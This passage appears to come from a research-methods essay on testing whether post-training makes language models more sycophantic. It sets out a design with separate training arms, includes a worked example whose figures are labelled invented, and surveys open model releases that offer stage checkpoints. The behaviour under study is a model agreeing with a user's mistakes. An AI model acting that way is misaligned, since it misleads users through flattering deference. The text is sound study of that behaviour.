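Researchers should claim "no change" only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies inside a margin chosen in advance, such as 2 percentage points. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a small study will miss most differences.

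If the behaviour increases, the training arms help identify the cause.

| Result | Likely source of the increase |
|---|---|
| It appears at SFT, with human-written and machine-written answers alike | Something SFT does whoever writes the answers |
| It appears at SFT, only with machine-written answers | Habits inherited from other assistants |
| It appears in the standard arm only | The raters' preference for agreement |
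| It appears equally in the standard and agreement-neutral arms, but not the random arm | Something else the raters like |
| It appears equally in all three arms | The training process, whatever the raters chose |
| It appears in the standard arm after full SFT, but not after little SFT | An interaction between SFT and the preference stage |

Several of these can be true at once, in which case the differences between arms give the approximate size of each.

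### An invented example

The figures below are invented. Each is the percentage of 3,000 questions on which a model agreed with the user's mistake, averaged over the three formats. The figures for the trained arms are also averaged over three runs.

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Deliberate elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.0% | 40% |
| SFT | 6.0% | 48% |
| SFT, then random labels | 6.2% | 49% |
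| SFT, then agreement-neutral labels | 4.1% | 55% |
| SFT, then standard labels | 5.0% | 66% |
| Final, after RLVR on the standard arm | 5.0% | 66% |
| Little SFT | 7.5% | 42% |
| Little SFT, then random labels | 7.4% | 43% |
| Little SFT, then standard labels | 6.0% | 60% |

From the base model to the final model, the rate of the behaviour falls by 3 points on ordinary prompts, with a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 4.3 that counts only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Under elicitation, the rate rises by 26 points, give or take about 2.4. Post-training has made the behaviour rarer in ordinary use but easier to elicit, so each explanation is correct about one of the two rates.

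Of the 26 points, SFT contributes 8 and the preference stage 18. Of those 18, training on random labels accounts for 1, the raters' other preferences for 6, and their preference for agreement for 11. If the three standard runs scored 63%, 66% and 69% and the three agreement-neutral runs scored 53%, 55% and 57%, the 95% interval for the 11-point contribution would be about 5 to 17 points. The preference for agreement therefore matters, but three runs per arm are too few to show precisely how much. Full SFT isn't necessary for the standard labels to have an effect, since they produce scores 17 points higher than random labels with or without it.

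On ordinary prompts, the sycophancy rate is 5.0% in the standard arm and 4.1% in the agreement-neutral arm. This difference could easily be due to chance. Detecting a difference this small would take about 8,400 questions per model and more training runs.

Now suppose the researchers look only at questions whose answers the base and final models hold equally firmly, and find an ordinary rate of 9% for the base model and 12% for the final model. At equal firmness, then, the final model defers more. The overall rate still falls from 8% to 5% because the final model holds its answers more firmly overall.

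The conclusion could also depend on the format. If the base model scored 7%, 8% and 9% in the three formats, sycophancy would be lower after post-training in all of them. If it scored 3%, 8% and 13%, the average would still be 8%, but a researcher who used only the first format would report that post-training increased sycophancy.

### What current releases allow

OLMo 3 is the most convenient place to start, but its preference stage used DPO, and results from one lineage may not generalise. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, identifies two lineages with base, SFT and RLHF checkpoints, InternLM2 7B and Nemotron-Cascade. Researchers could use these to repeat the main comparison on models trained with RLHF in the narrow sense. However, Nemotron-Cascade starts from a Qwen3 base model, and Qwen3's developers have not disclosed its pretraining data.

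Researchers could repeat most of the design with two releases from autumn 2026. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes checkpoints from pretraining, midtraining, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, as well as the data mixtures and code. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a separate download for each stage of post-training, and its developers have published the SFT data and the preference pairs. Users must accept a use policy before downloading the models. Because Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before DPO, it would also help test whether the order of the stages matters.

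Other releases cover only part of what the study needs:

- Prelude 9B, from the European consortium OpenEuroLLM, is a base model with earlier checkpoints and training logs. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) reported that the data for its last training phase was not yet public. Researchers would have to do all the post-training themselves.
- Olmicro is a set of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, which Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) released in November 2026 with checkpoints from throughout training. The announcement mentions no post-trained versions. The models could still provide a cheap test of how pretraining text affects sycophancy, since researchers can continue training from any checkpoint with different data.
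- K2 Horizon is a set of six models that MBZUAI (2026), a university in Abu Dhabi, announced as fully open, the largest with 375 billion parameters. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reported that the release included intermediate checkpoints. But the largest model's own page, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, listed only the final checkpoint as available and promised the others, the data and the code for later.

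Such openness is rare. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Mozilla examined 16 notable releases and found that none included the complete data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Even developers who publish a model's weights may not release its base model, as Ettinger and colleagues note of Qwen 3 32B.

The most widely used assistants are the hardest to study because, as CNA reported, OpenAI and Anthropic don't release their models for download or disclose the data behind them. Outsiders can measure how often a finished assistant agrees with mistakes, how easily they can make it do so, and whether it has changed since the last version. But they can't repeat the preference stage with different labels or measure the base model, so they can't fill in the first two columns of the table of conclusions.

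A developer could allow the main comparison without publishing any weights by letting outside researchers send prompts to its base model and to the checkpoint from each training stage. The models would carry neutral labels, so the researchers wouldn't know which one wrote each reply until they had scored them all. The developer would have to run the training arms itself and disclose how much assistant-written text the base model had seen, because outsiders could not otherwise tell whether that text had contaminated the baseline.

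Until then, the best available evidence about larger models is the trend across smaller ones. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists OLMo 2 lineages at 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, each with public base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints. If post-training changed sycophancy in the same direction at all four sizes, it would be reasonable to guess that a somewhat larger model would change similarly. That guess would be much weaker for a commercial assistant, whose developer may have used different data and raters and a different sequence of training stages.
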